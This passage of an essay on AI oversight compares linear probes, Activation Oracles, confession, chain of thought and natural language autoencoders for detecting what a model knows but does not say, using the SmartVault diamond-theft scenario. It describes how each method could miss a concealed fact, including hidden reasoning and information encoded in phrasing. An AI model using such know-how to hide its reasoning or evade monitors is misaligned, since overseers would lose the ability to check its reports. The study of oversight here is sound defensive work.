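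A delay of a few sentences matters little to an overseer who reads the complete response. It matters more that a network can work something out without writing it down. Neither study's model kept a decisive fact out of its response altogether, but the SmartVault predictor could, because it outputs video and writes no reasoning. A language model in its place might have to write down some of its steps if the theft were hard enough to detect, as with the harder science questions. If it could recognise the theft immediately, the overseer might find no sign of it in the text.

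A probe isn't always necessary to learn a model's answer before the model states it. On MMLU, forced answering also revealed the answer early, and it requires only the ability to interrupt the model. But a model that intends to lie can still do so when interrupted.

### Models that put activations into words

A linear probe answers only one question. An *Activation Oracle* is a language model trained to read activations and answer any question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, usually start with a copy of the model they want to examine. They give the copy a prompt that contains placeholder symbols and a question, such as "Is this statement true?" After the copy's second layer, they add an activation $v$ from the original model to the copy's own activation $h$ at each placeholder:

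$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for length, so the formula stretches or shrinks $v$ to the length of $h$ before adding it to $h$. For example, if $h$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a $v$ of (0, 2) becomes (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9). The copy then answers the question as it would answer one about an ordinary text.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions that the original model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after the activations. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on Cywiński and colleagues' secret-keeping models. The oracles identified the coded instructions 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier method that read activations. They identified the Taboo word 21% of the time, against 4%. They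 also matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three kinds of secret.

The oracles could sometimes recover facts that appeared nowhere in the prompt. The researchers taught models the tastes of 100 invented people, then collected activations from sentences that gave only a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The low scores are hard to judge because nobody knows how much of this information the activations contained.

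Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty. Another problem is *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the text the original model was reading and answers from that. The oracle may then answer correctly without having learned anything that a careful reader of that text would not know.

Text inversion is very close to what the human simulator does. In the SmartVault, an oracle could reconstruct a scene with a diamond on a pedestal and conclude that the diamond is safe. This risk is greater than with a linear probe, because the oracle is a language model and can work out what a person would conclude. It is trained on questions whose answers people or other AI systems already know, so its labels don't favour a direct translator either.

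Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make text inversion less useful. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The answer had to be hard to infer from the text of the first part but plausibly present in its activations. This change improved their oracle more than any other, and its score on their new benchmark, where guessing scores 0, rose from 0.244 to 0.435.

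This training rewards an oracle for using information beyond the visible text. But the correct answer to each question is what the model wrote next. If the model never writes that the diamond is gone, no training question will have that answer. The oracle might still learn to report facts the model doesn't write down, or it might learn only to predict what the model will write.

The improved oracle's answers still often contain invented details. Bauer and colleagues reduce this by asking each question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight replies agree. On Taboo, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3% among the answers kept, but the oracle answered only 19.4% of the questions. Requiring agreement filters out random guesses, but it would not remove consistent mistakes, including those of a good human simulator, which would give the same answer every time.

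When Bauer and colleagues gave oracles extra training on particular tasks, the oracles never did better than simple linear probes. An overseer who can state the question in advance therefore has little reason to prefer an oracle. Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles for open questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning, and think they could be especially valuable when a model works something out without writing it down.

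They are most optimistic about a newer method, *natural language autoencoders*, from Fraser-Taliente and others. An autoencoder learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. Here the input is an activation, and the compressed form is a description in words. A description is good if the activation can be rebuilt from it, so nobody needs to know the right answer. This removes one route to the human simulator, but people could still misunderstand the description. Its phrasing, as well as its meaning, could help to rebuild the activation, much as a reporter in the SmartVault contest could hide information in its choice of words.

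### Questions that nobody can answer

The five methods depend on different things when the overseer can't check an answer.

| Method | What the overseer has to rely on | How it could miss the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model trained to be honest | Honesty on other subjects carries over | The model states what people would conclude |
| Confession | The truth is easier to tell than a story the judge would accept | The judge accepts a report that leaves out the theft |
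| Chain of thought | The model needs to write down the decisive step | The network recognises the theft without writing anything |
| Activation Oracle | The oracle has learned to report more than the text contains | It reconstructs the scene and answers from that |
| Linear probe | The direction for truth on easy statements works on hard ones | It follows what people would accept |

The best experimental stand-in for the SmartVault may be the model that followed instructions in cipher. Wang and colleagues used the key to score the model's answers, but not in their methods for making it honest. The most effective combination of training and prompting made it honest about 80% of the time or more. It once revealed an instruction to "treat each moment like high drama". An overseer without the key could partly confirm this by checking whether the model's reply to the same coded message was melodramatic.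 An overseer of the SmartVault couldn't confirm a theft this way, because the only visible result is a picture that looks normal.

Repeated questioning has the same limit. If each reply has a 30% chance of being honest, the chance that at least one of four is honest is

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76$$

provided the replies are independent. An auditor who can investigate each reply needs only one honest one. If three replies say the diamond is safe and one says it is gone, the vault's overseer can't tell which to believe.

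When the overseer is only vetoing plans, it can reject any plan that even one method flags, because rejecting a good plan does little harm. Suppose three methods each wrongly flag 10% of good plans. If their errors are independent, the overseer rejects about 27% of good plans and still has plenty left. A bad plan would get through only if all three methods missed it.

They are quite likely to miss the same plans, though. Honesty training, the labels for a probe and most of an oracle's training questions all come from cases where somebody knew the answer. All three methods could pass every test in those cases by reporting what people would conclude, and they would then report that the diamond is safe when it isn't. A warning from one method is therefore more useful to the overseer than agreement among them. A probe's main advantage over the other two is that it is simpler, so it has fewer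 ways to fail.
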